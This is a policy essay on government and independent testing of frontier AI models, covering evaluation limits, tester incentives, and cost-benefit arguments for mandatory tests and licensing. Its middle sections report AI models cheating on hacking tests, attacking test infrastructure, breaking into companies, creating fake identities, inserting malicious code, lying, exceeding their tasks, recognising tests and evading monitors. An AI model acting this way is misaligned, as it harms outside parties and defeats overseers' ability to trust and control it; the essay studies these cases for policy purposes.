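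The three would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of the Mythos announcement. The timing suggests officials wanted better coordination during an emergency. White House involvement may therefore have begun well before the public heard about it.

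CAISI was in a weak position to resist pressure. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. In April the administration appointed a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, then served as acting director. Staff who saw a director dismissed so quickly may hesitate to give the White House an unwelcome result.

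Some critics worried that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, the Associated Press reported. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Britain's experience offers some support for the second view, since Andy Burnham moved AISI into a department close to his own office without stopping it from publishing detailed results.

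CAISSI did stop publishing its research. It and AISI released an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped. No public evidence shows that anyone changed a finding. Without the reports, though, outsiders cannot check the results, and political appointees can describe them however they like. The same problem applies to the suspension of Fable 5, for which the government says it relied on its own evaluation, which the public has never seen.

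### When should a supporter's interests matter?

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups in the American South benefited from laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting people worried about catastrophe as the Baptists and companies seeking protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

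The comparison is useful, but it does not show that a rule is bad. Whether bars should close on Sundays depends on the effects of drinking and of the law, not on who profits from the law. A test that catches a dangerous model is equally valuable whether its supporters want to prevent an attack, sell audits or embarrass a competitor. Opponents have interests too. Venture capitalists can lose money when a release is delayed, but that does not make their warnings about delay false.

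Self-interest matters more when someone asks others to trust a claim they can't check. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. A neutral laboratory flags 18 of them as dangerous, along with 8 of the 80 safe models. The chance that a model it flags is dangerous is 18 ÷ 26, or about 69%. A company that gains publicity from alarming announcements also flags 18 of the dangerous models, but it flags 48 of the safe ones. If the company flags a model, the chance that it is dangerous is only 18 ÷ 66, or about 27%.

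The company's warning is still some evidence, since the chance was 20% before the company gave it. An official should look for a second source, such as the one AISI provided for Mythos. Once an independent team has repeated a result, the motives of the company that first announced it matter much less.

Claims that hurt the speaker deserve more trust. OpenAI gained little from admitting that its staff had missed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, so that admission is more credible than its assurances about improvements. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 is harder to judge because Amazon has competing interests. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and could lose money if Anthropic suffers, but it also develops rival models.

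Self-interest should also lower trust when it affects which evidence people see. A developer can publish one accurate test result and leave out three less favorable ones. A government can announce that a model failed a secret evaluation without revealing how close the result was. Outsiders would find no error in either statement, so they would also need a list of the tests that the developer or government had planned to run, and the results of all of them.

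## Can the tests detect the dangers used to justify them?

Even a tester with nothing to gain can wrongly report that a model is safe, because the test may cover the wrong danger or the model may behave differently once people start using it. How much this matters depends on the danger. The table compares the main dangers as of December 2026.

| Danger | Tests that look for it | What they can miss |
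|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The classified US benchmark; voluntary tests by the US and British testing bodies; developers' tests under EU law | How a model would do against active defenders |
| Biological weapons | Voluntary tests by the US and British testing bodies; developers' tests under the EU's code | Whether people could do the laboratory work |
| Loss of control | AISI tests by agreement; developers' tests under the EU's code | Rare behaviour, and behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test |
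| Forbidden political content | China's content assessment | Answers that change after an update |
| Unfair treatment | China's questions on discrimination | Decisions that employers or landlords make with the model's help |
| Job losses | None | Everything |

Tests most closely match the dangers officials cite in China, where officials worry about what a chatbot writes and testers can read its answers. The American benchmark fits officials' worry about attacks on banks, but it doesn't measure loss of control, which the White House accord and the president's task force took up in the autumn.

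Hacking and loss of control overlap, because a model that can't hack will struggle to break out of a secure environment. But loss of control also depends on what a model does when nobody has told it to attack. OpenAI was already measuring the hacking ability of the models that broke into Hugging Face, but its staff would not have known from a high score that the agents would use that ability on a real company.

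### When a score is too low or too high

A model may have abilities that a test fails to bring out. Drawing them out is called elicitation, and it includes writing better instructions and supplying better software tools. Better tools consistently raised models' scores on AISI's hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A model that falls below a threshold in June could therefore exceed it in December without further training.

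Tests can also run out of difficult tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not say how much more the model could do. It judged the improvement roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

Cheating causes the opposite error by inflating results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the exercise. Testers couldn't rely on asking the models about it, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and believes no successful cheating has inflated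 those results, but cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low score can also hide behaviour that is more worrying than many successes would be. One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

### When a model recognises a test

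Recent models can often detect that they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Detection does little to weaken the evidence from a successful hacking test, because a model can't fake a working exploit. But it is a serious problem for tests of how a model behaves without supervision, since a model could behave well only during the test.

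The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that a model can cheat less when told it is being tested. Given a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester who used only the labelled version would see about a fifth as much cheating from Fable 5.2 as one who used the unlabelled version.

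In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. A false purpose moved scores in the opposite direction from the true one.

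The two results are compatible if models respond mainly to what they think the tester wants. The line in the Fable experiment mentioned behaviour, which nearly gave away the test's purpose. A model that mistook a safety test for a test of persistence, however, might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that models always look safer in tests than they are. They need to compare test results with behaviour in real use, which OpenAI has started to do regularly.

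When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. An official cannot tell from the 43% alone whether Mythos 5.2 is more or less safe than it appeared in the tests.

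### Monitoring as a second chance

Developers can try to catch what a test missed by monitoring a model in use. They typically have another AI model review its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warns that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. In simulations, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

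The institute had predicted a decline of this kind in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. Some of the changes came faster than the institute's researchers expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Much of this evidence shows what models can do when testers tell them to escape or hide something, but gives little indication of how often they would do so in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that needs a lot of reasoning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But monitoring seems to be getting weaker, which matters if a government accepts a weak test because it expects monitors to catch what the test misses.

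### Short tests and limited access

Outside testers often have little time with a model. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these limits, which helps readers judge the result, but it could not independently check everything the company told it.

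The tested version can also differ from the one customers receive. METR (2026) reached its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using a version that a later report labelled "early". The public saw those conclusions on 9 November, 47 days later.

The American framework allows government testers up to 30 days, which is still short for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. A tester who watches 50 runs has only about a 5% chance of seeing it:

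1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05

If a model goes wrong in one run out of 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Customers could easily start a million runs in a day, and about 1,000 of them would go wrong. Testers can improve their odds by designing situations that provoke the behaviour, but those situations may be easier for a model to recognise as tests.

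### Harm before release

Testing a finished model comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could also check whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of AI.

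*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot of embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work beside a company's staff for months. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, would gain work from this arrangement. Evaluators may find it harder to criticise staff they work with so closely, so someone other than the company should probably appoint and pay them.

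Government tests can do harm too. For a hacking exercise it reported in August, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

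The exercise revealed a loss of control that its scoring did not measure. A tester who recorded only whether the model found the hidden data would have missed it. The American benchmark could produce similar evidence if officials read the full records, but no public document says whether they do.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting access makes the tests safer but may make them a poorer guide to what an attacker could do.

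### What testing has changed

Tests have a good record of finding faults that a company can fix. AISI reportedly found biological weapons vulnerabilities before one launch. American testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

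The same month, Anthropic said that government testers had found a general method of evading its filters, and that it had redesigned the filters instead of blocking that one method. Later models were harder to break. AISI's testers needed minutes to find such a method for one generation and several hours for the next, though they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so government testing accounts for only part of the improvement.

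Companies' own tests have led to larger decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had hacking abilities at the critical level, the most serious in its own framework. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later explained that it had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back certain larger training runs for longer. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI had added an alignment test, which checked whether a model behaved as intended and could stop staff from using it internally.

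On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

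This is the best evidence that a test for something other than hacking or weapons can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is more credible than a promise. The company also had reason to look careful two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but publicity alone seems unlikely to explain giving up a launch. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

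The case is weaker evidence for government testing. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. The American benchmark would not have exposed the problem, because it doesn't measure deception or whether a model stays within its task. A less cautious company could have released the same model in the United States without failing any government test.

### Who should check the benchmark?

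Under the June order, the NSA director sets the threshold for hacking ability and also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government has both the role and the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

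These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They are less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the federation names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that works mainly for another department would be better placed to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong.

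The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The assessors could avoid much of the delay by examining the benchmark before a new model arrives and then rechecking only a sample of the NSA's decisions. Their checks would make errors in the hacking test easier to find, but would not extend the test to other dangers.

Officials have good reasons to keep the hacking tasks themselves secret. Once they publish a task, it may soon end up in developers' training data, and a high score could then reflect memory instead of skill. A model is also more likely to recognise a test described in its training data. The best tasks may use software flaws that nobody has fixed, or methods that American spies have seen foreign hackers use.

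Officials can do all this and still disclose how the benchmark works. China's standard for chatbots specifies the number of questions, the subjects and the pass marks, while companies write their own question banks. American officials could publish how many attempts a model gets, which tools it has and how often the test gives wrong results for models whose abilities they already know. They could also publish old tasks once software makers have fixed the flaws.

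Secrecy is harder to justify for tests of loss of control, because researchers still disagree about how to run them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" across the wider field. Officials could keep the exact scenarios secret so that models don't recognise them, but outside researchers need to know the methods to find their faults.

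## How much evidence should a government need before it requires a test?

A compulsory test delays a useful product and sometimes gives the wrong result, so a government needs some reason to think a danger is real before requiring a test. Some people would wait until harm has occurred, while others would act on predictions of harm, or even just because nobody knows whether the product is safe. The choice matters most for disasters that have never happened, because a government that waits for harm can't prevent the first one.

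### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues wrote to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until people understood the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the dangers it adds to those of older computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a milder position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), reserving "a high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for light rules on weaker evidence.

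At least one alarm about AI has already proved false. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A law passed in those months could have restricted a model that now looks harmless.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known academic sceptics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict a technology because of speculative forecasts. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*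 (2026) introduces their later essay on the downsides of extraordinary government intervention. They want governments to improve ordinary policymaking, partly because later technologies will need it too.

Waiting for demonstrated harm works well when the first harm is small enough to learn from. The break-ins of July 2026 were small enough, and even someone who insists on demonstrated harm could cite them to support rules on containing tests and reporting incidents. But they provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone start a pandemic. If a government waited for demonstrated harm before requiring a test for that risk, it would act only after a model had helped start a pandemic.

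### Lack of evidence as a reason for rules

Under the precautionary principle, governments can act before they are certain of harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions of the principle require whoever introduces a technology to prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strict version contradicts itself, because precautions carry risks too. For example, withholding a model from the public because it can hack software also stops people from using it to repair software.

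In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a narrower argument that largely avoids this objection. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules can supply the missing knowledge.

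They also think a government that relies on existing evidence will overlook some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. And a good safety record may mean only that a rare failure hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of that record.

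Casper and his co-authors also describe a "deny and delay" strategy from debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries funded doubtful science and then called for more research before anyone acted. To show how familiar the wording is, they print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the speakers. One comes from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047.

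The striking resemblance does not show that Lofgren was wrong, because someone who correctly doubted a false alarm would have used much the same words. The history is better evidence about incentives, since it shows that a company whose research finds a danger may prefer to keep the question open.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks internally and through third parties, documenting how to shut them down, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the rules, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, which was to set up a government institute for AI.

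Most of the proposals require companies to keep written records. Lawyers often advise companies against recording dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that must keep records for outsiders to inspect can't follow that advice, and it has a stronger reason to fix what it finds. President Biden's interim reporting duty was weak in this respect because it covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, and a cautious lawyer could have recommended running fewer.

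Opponents worry that information-gathering will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering it. That is a fair answer for a legislature that debates published findings, but it is less reassuring after June 2026, when officials restricted Fable 5 based on an evaluation that nobody outside government has seen.

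The three researchers describe the burden of registering a model as practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. A test that delays a release by a month is also a process rule by their definition, but its burden is not negligible. A government can justify requiring registration simply because it doesn't know how likely the danger is, but it needs at least a rough idea of that likelihood to justify a month's delay.

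### What the California group counted as evidence

Newsom asked three experts to lead the study that followed his veto. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had co-written the 2024 article on evidence-based policy, and several of her co-authors helped with the study. Casper and his co-authors had criticised the article because five of its authors, including Li, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That criticism was reasonable, but the group Li co-led went on to recommend many of the same evidence-producing measures as her critics.

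*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, alongside observed harms. It notes that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They can do so because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do, so their predictions deserve less weight. For example, forecasters misjudged the results of the laboratory trial of AI and novice biologists.

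The group used the example of tobacco to argue for openness. By 1954, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but publicly stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998 the four largest companies settled with state governments, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

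Oil companies also learned of a danger before the public did. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by a quarter by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at Exxon later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, but the company described such projections as speculative. The California group concluded that governments should respect a company's expertise and have someone independent check its claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

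These two cases are good arguments for making developers disclose what they already know. They are less useful when the developer doesn't know either, as is often true of biological weapons.

The early internet fits that position better. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers warned about weak security as early as the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues infer that governments can easily influence a technology only for a limited time. But a pre-release test in the 1970s might not have helped, because the danger grew with the number of machines connected.

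The report also describes rules that worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. Seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. Building codes improved through trial and error without stopping construction. In both cases, however, officials could learn from many separate accidents, none of which threatened a whole country. The group acknowledges that people can protect themselves by wearing a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

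All the main cases involve warnings that turned out to be right, so they cannot show how often warnings are wrong. In 1977 Congress required cancer warnings on products containing the sweetener saccharin after experiments on rats. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the rat results did not apply to people. A fair sample of history would include such cases, but it would probably still support cheap measures such as labels and disclosure, because a mistaken label does limited damage.

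### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must weigh risks and benefits before much scientific evidence exists. Measures they adopt early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present the same dilemma but warn more strongly about the danger of acting early. They say early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful" and may become entrenched. They make no policy recommendations. Kapoor and Stephen Casper both belonged to the writing group, so people who disagree about regulation could agree on this description of the problem.

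The review attributes the lack of evidence partly to gaps in the science and partly to secrecy. Researchers cannot yet explain why a model produces a particular output or give a numerical guarantee that it will avoid a particular harm. Developers also don't publish some of what they know, such as what they trained a model on and what went wrong during development. A disclosure law can greatly reduce secrecy, but it can help only a little with the scientific gaps, which take experiments to close.

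Tests alone do not remove the dilemma either. Bengio and his co-authors describe an "evaluation gap" between how models do in tests and how they behave in use. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and his co-authors therefore warn that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low.

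Some companies have tried to avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would make them act. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain ability. A government could write a law in the same way. The difficult part is choosing what to do when the evidence is unclear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. This precautionary standard was reasonable for a safeguard such as a filter, which leaves the product on sale.

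*Radical Optionality* proposes a similar compromise. It assumes that an AI transition as important as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it will take. Because governments need years to build the necessary expertise, the paper argues that they should start before they know which rules they want. This is a strong argument for funding a state testing body, but it does not settle whether developers should have to wait for that body's results before release.

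### A worked example

A simple calculation can show what people who disagree about compulsory tests are disagreeing about. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a government is considering a 30-day test of every new frontier model, and let

- p be the chance that a model would cause a disaster if its developer released it untested
- s be the chance that the test detects the danger
- m be the share of the loss that people can then avert
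- L be the size of the loss.

The test pays if

p × s × m × L > cost of the test.

Say that the test detects half of all dangerous models, that a warning averts half of the loss, and that the disaster would cost $100 billion. Each day of delay costs $10 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, or $300 million in all. The direct cost of testing is small by comparison. The test then pays if

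p > $300 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.012, or 1.2%.

That is about one model in 83. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, p needs to exceed only 0.12%, or about one model in 830. Other changes affect this threshold just as much.

| Change to the first example | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.2% |
| The loss would be $1 trillion | 0.12% |
| The delay lasts 13 days | 0.52% |
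| The test detects only one dangerous model in ten | 6% |
| Other models already make most of the harm possible, so this one adds only $10 billion | 12% |

The 13-day delay is the one OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had in the summer of 2026. Casado's question about marginal risk is a good one because, as the last row shows, a test is ten times harder to justify when the model adds little to what attackers already have.

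False alarms raise the bar further. Let f be the chance that the test flags a safe model, and D the cost of each such mistake. The condition becomes

p × s × m × L > cost of the test + (1 − p) × f × D.

If the test flags 10% of safe models and each false alarm adds 60 days of delay, at a cost of $600 million, p must exceed about 1.4% instead of 1.2%. If each false alarm keeps a model off the market for a year, p must exceed 2.6%. (The formula leaves out the extra delay to models that really are dangerous, which is small by comparison.)

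Most alarms would be false even when the test is worthwhile. If p = 1.4%, 14 of every 1,000 models would be dangerous. The test would detect 7 of them and also flag about 99 safe models, so about 7% of alarms would be correct. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to examine a model more closely, but not to announce that it is dangerous.

### Why p is the disputed figure

Officials can estimate most of the other numbers. They can measure s and f by running the test on models whose abilities they already know, and they can ask developers what a month's sales are worth. But no AI model has yet caused a disaster on this scale, so officials have no past cases from which to estimate p. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint about estimates of the risk from human-level AI in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024): "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

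Expert surveys cannot supply p, because the researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment covers everything AI might ever do, whereas p concerns only the next model. Officials cannot avoid the problem by assuming a larger disaster either. If L is $1 quadrillion, several years of the whole world's output, the test is worth its cost when p exceeds about one in 830,000. Nobody can tell a probability of one in 830,000 from one in 80 million, so officials could use the calculation to justify nearly any precaution. Opponents could likewise raise the estimated cost of the test by supposing that the delayed model might cure a major disease.

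p is the product of two probabilities, the chance that a model has a dangerous ability and the chance that, if it does, someone or the model itself uses that ability to cause a disaster. If the first is 30% and the second is 4%, p is 1.2%. Tests can narrow down the first number. Police and intelligence agencies know more about the second, at least for human attackers. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Such records would help to estimate how often people misuse AI, but they would be much less useful for estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

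### Paying to find out

A study can be worth running because it improves later decisions, even if it doesn't stop a dangerous model itself. Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that p is 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 2%. Their average estimate is 0.56%. Because this is below the 1.2% threshold, they would not require the 30-day test.

Suppose they could run a study to find out which figure is right. If p were 0.2%, they would still not require a test. If it were 2%, each test would bring a net gain of $200 million (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 billion, less the $300 million delay), or $2 billion over the next ten models. The chance of this second result is one in five, so the study is worth up to $400 million before they know the result.

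The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. No real trial would fully settle the question, but one that provided even a hundredth of the value of a full answer would be worth its cost. This is the best version of the argument that ignorance is a reason to test, because it requires only a reasonable chance that officials would learn something that changed their decision.

The argument supports some kinds of test more strongly than others. Officials would learn little about p from routine screening, because even at the higher figure only one model in a hundred would be both dangerous and detected. They would learn more from studies of what people can do with a model, which researchers can often run on models already on sale, without delaying a release. A government could therefore pay for such studies, and require developers to cooperate and disclose their own results, well before it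 had enough evidence to impose a waiting period.

### Does the same argument support licensing?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sees licensing as a possible later stage of testing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a progression in which companies first share their own test results, then independent bodies test the models, and eventually regulators decide whether to authorise the riskiest ones. He calls the last step "release gate regulation". Regulators could ask for more tests or stronger safeguards if the results were not good enough. He notes that regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance, and that only a few very rich companies would need approval.

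The argument for a test does give some support to this, because a warning averts nothing if the developer ignores it. In the formula, m would be zero. But a licence should have to justify what it adds to a test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers would act properly on 80% of bad results without compulsion. Forcing them to act on the rest raises m from 0.4 to 0.5. If waiting for the official decision adds 15 days to every release, at a cost of $150 million, the licence is worth adding only if

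p > $150 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 × $100 billion) = 3%.

If developers ignored half of all bad results, the figure would fall to 1.2%. The case for licensing therefore depends partly on how companies behave, which tests of models cannot measure. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own test, but weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, its staff had let an evaluation continue despite a warning.

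A government could also let models go on sale after the test unless officials block one that failed. Models that passed would face no extra delay. Assuming the same 10% false alarm rate and 60-day delays as before, wrongly blocking safe models would cost about $12 million on average per model tested, counting only cases in which the developer would have ignored the alarm. The benefits of adding this power to an existing test would exceed the costs if p were above about 0.24%. On these numbers, a power to block is much easier to justify than a licence.

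Officials could shrink the difference by deciding on licences within the original 30 days, but the two systems would still treat unclear results differently. A testing law with a power to block lets the developer release a model unless officials have evidence of danger, whereas a licence makes the developer wait until it has evidence of safety. Bengio and his co-authors found that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid specific harms. A strict licensing body would therefore have to refuse nearly every model, while a lenient one would officially approve models whose safety nobody had established. This gap in scientific knowledge is a good reason to require tests, but it is also a reason for caution about licences.

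That could change as tests improve. Licensing is also easier to defend when a release cannot be reversed. For example, officials cannot block a very capable model once its weights have been published.

Governments may end up licensing models without deciding to. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticised the White House for intervening over Anthropic's Mythos without specific legal authority or a concrete threshold. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A testing law could reduce the need to improvise if it stated what evidence officials must have before they block a model, how long they may take, and how a developer can appeal.
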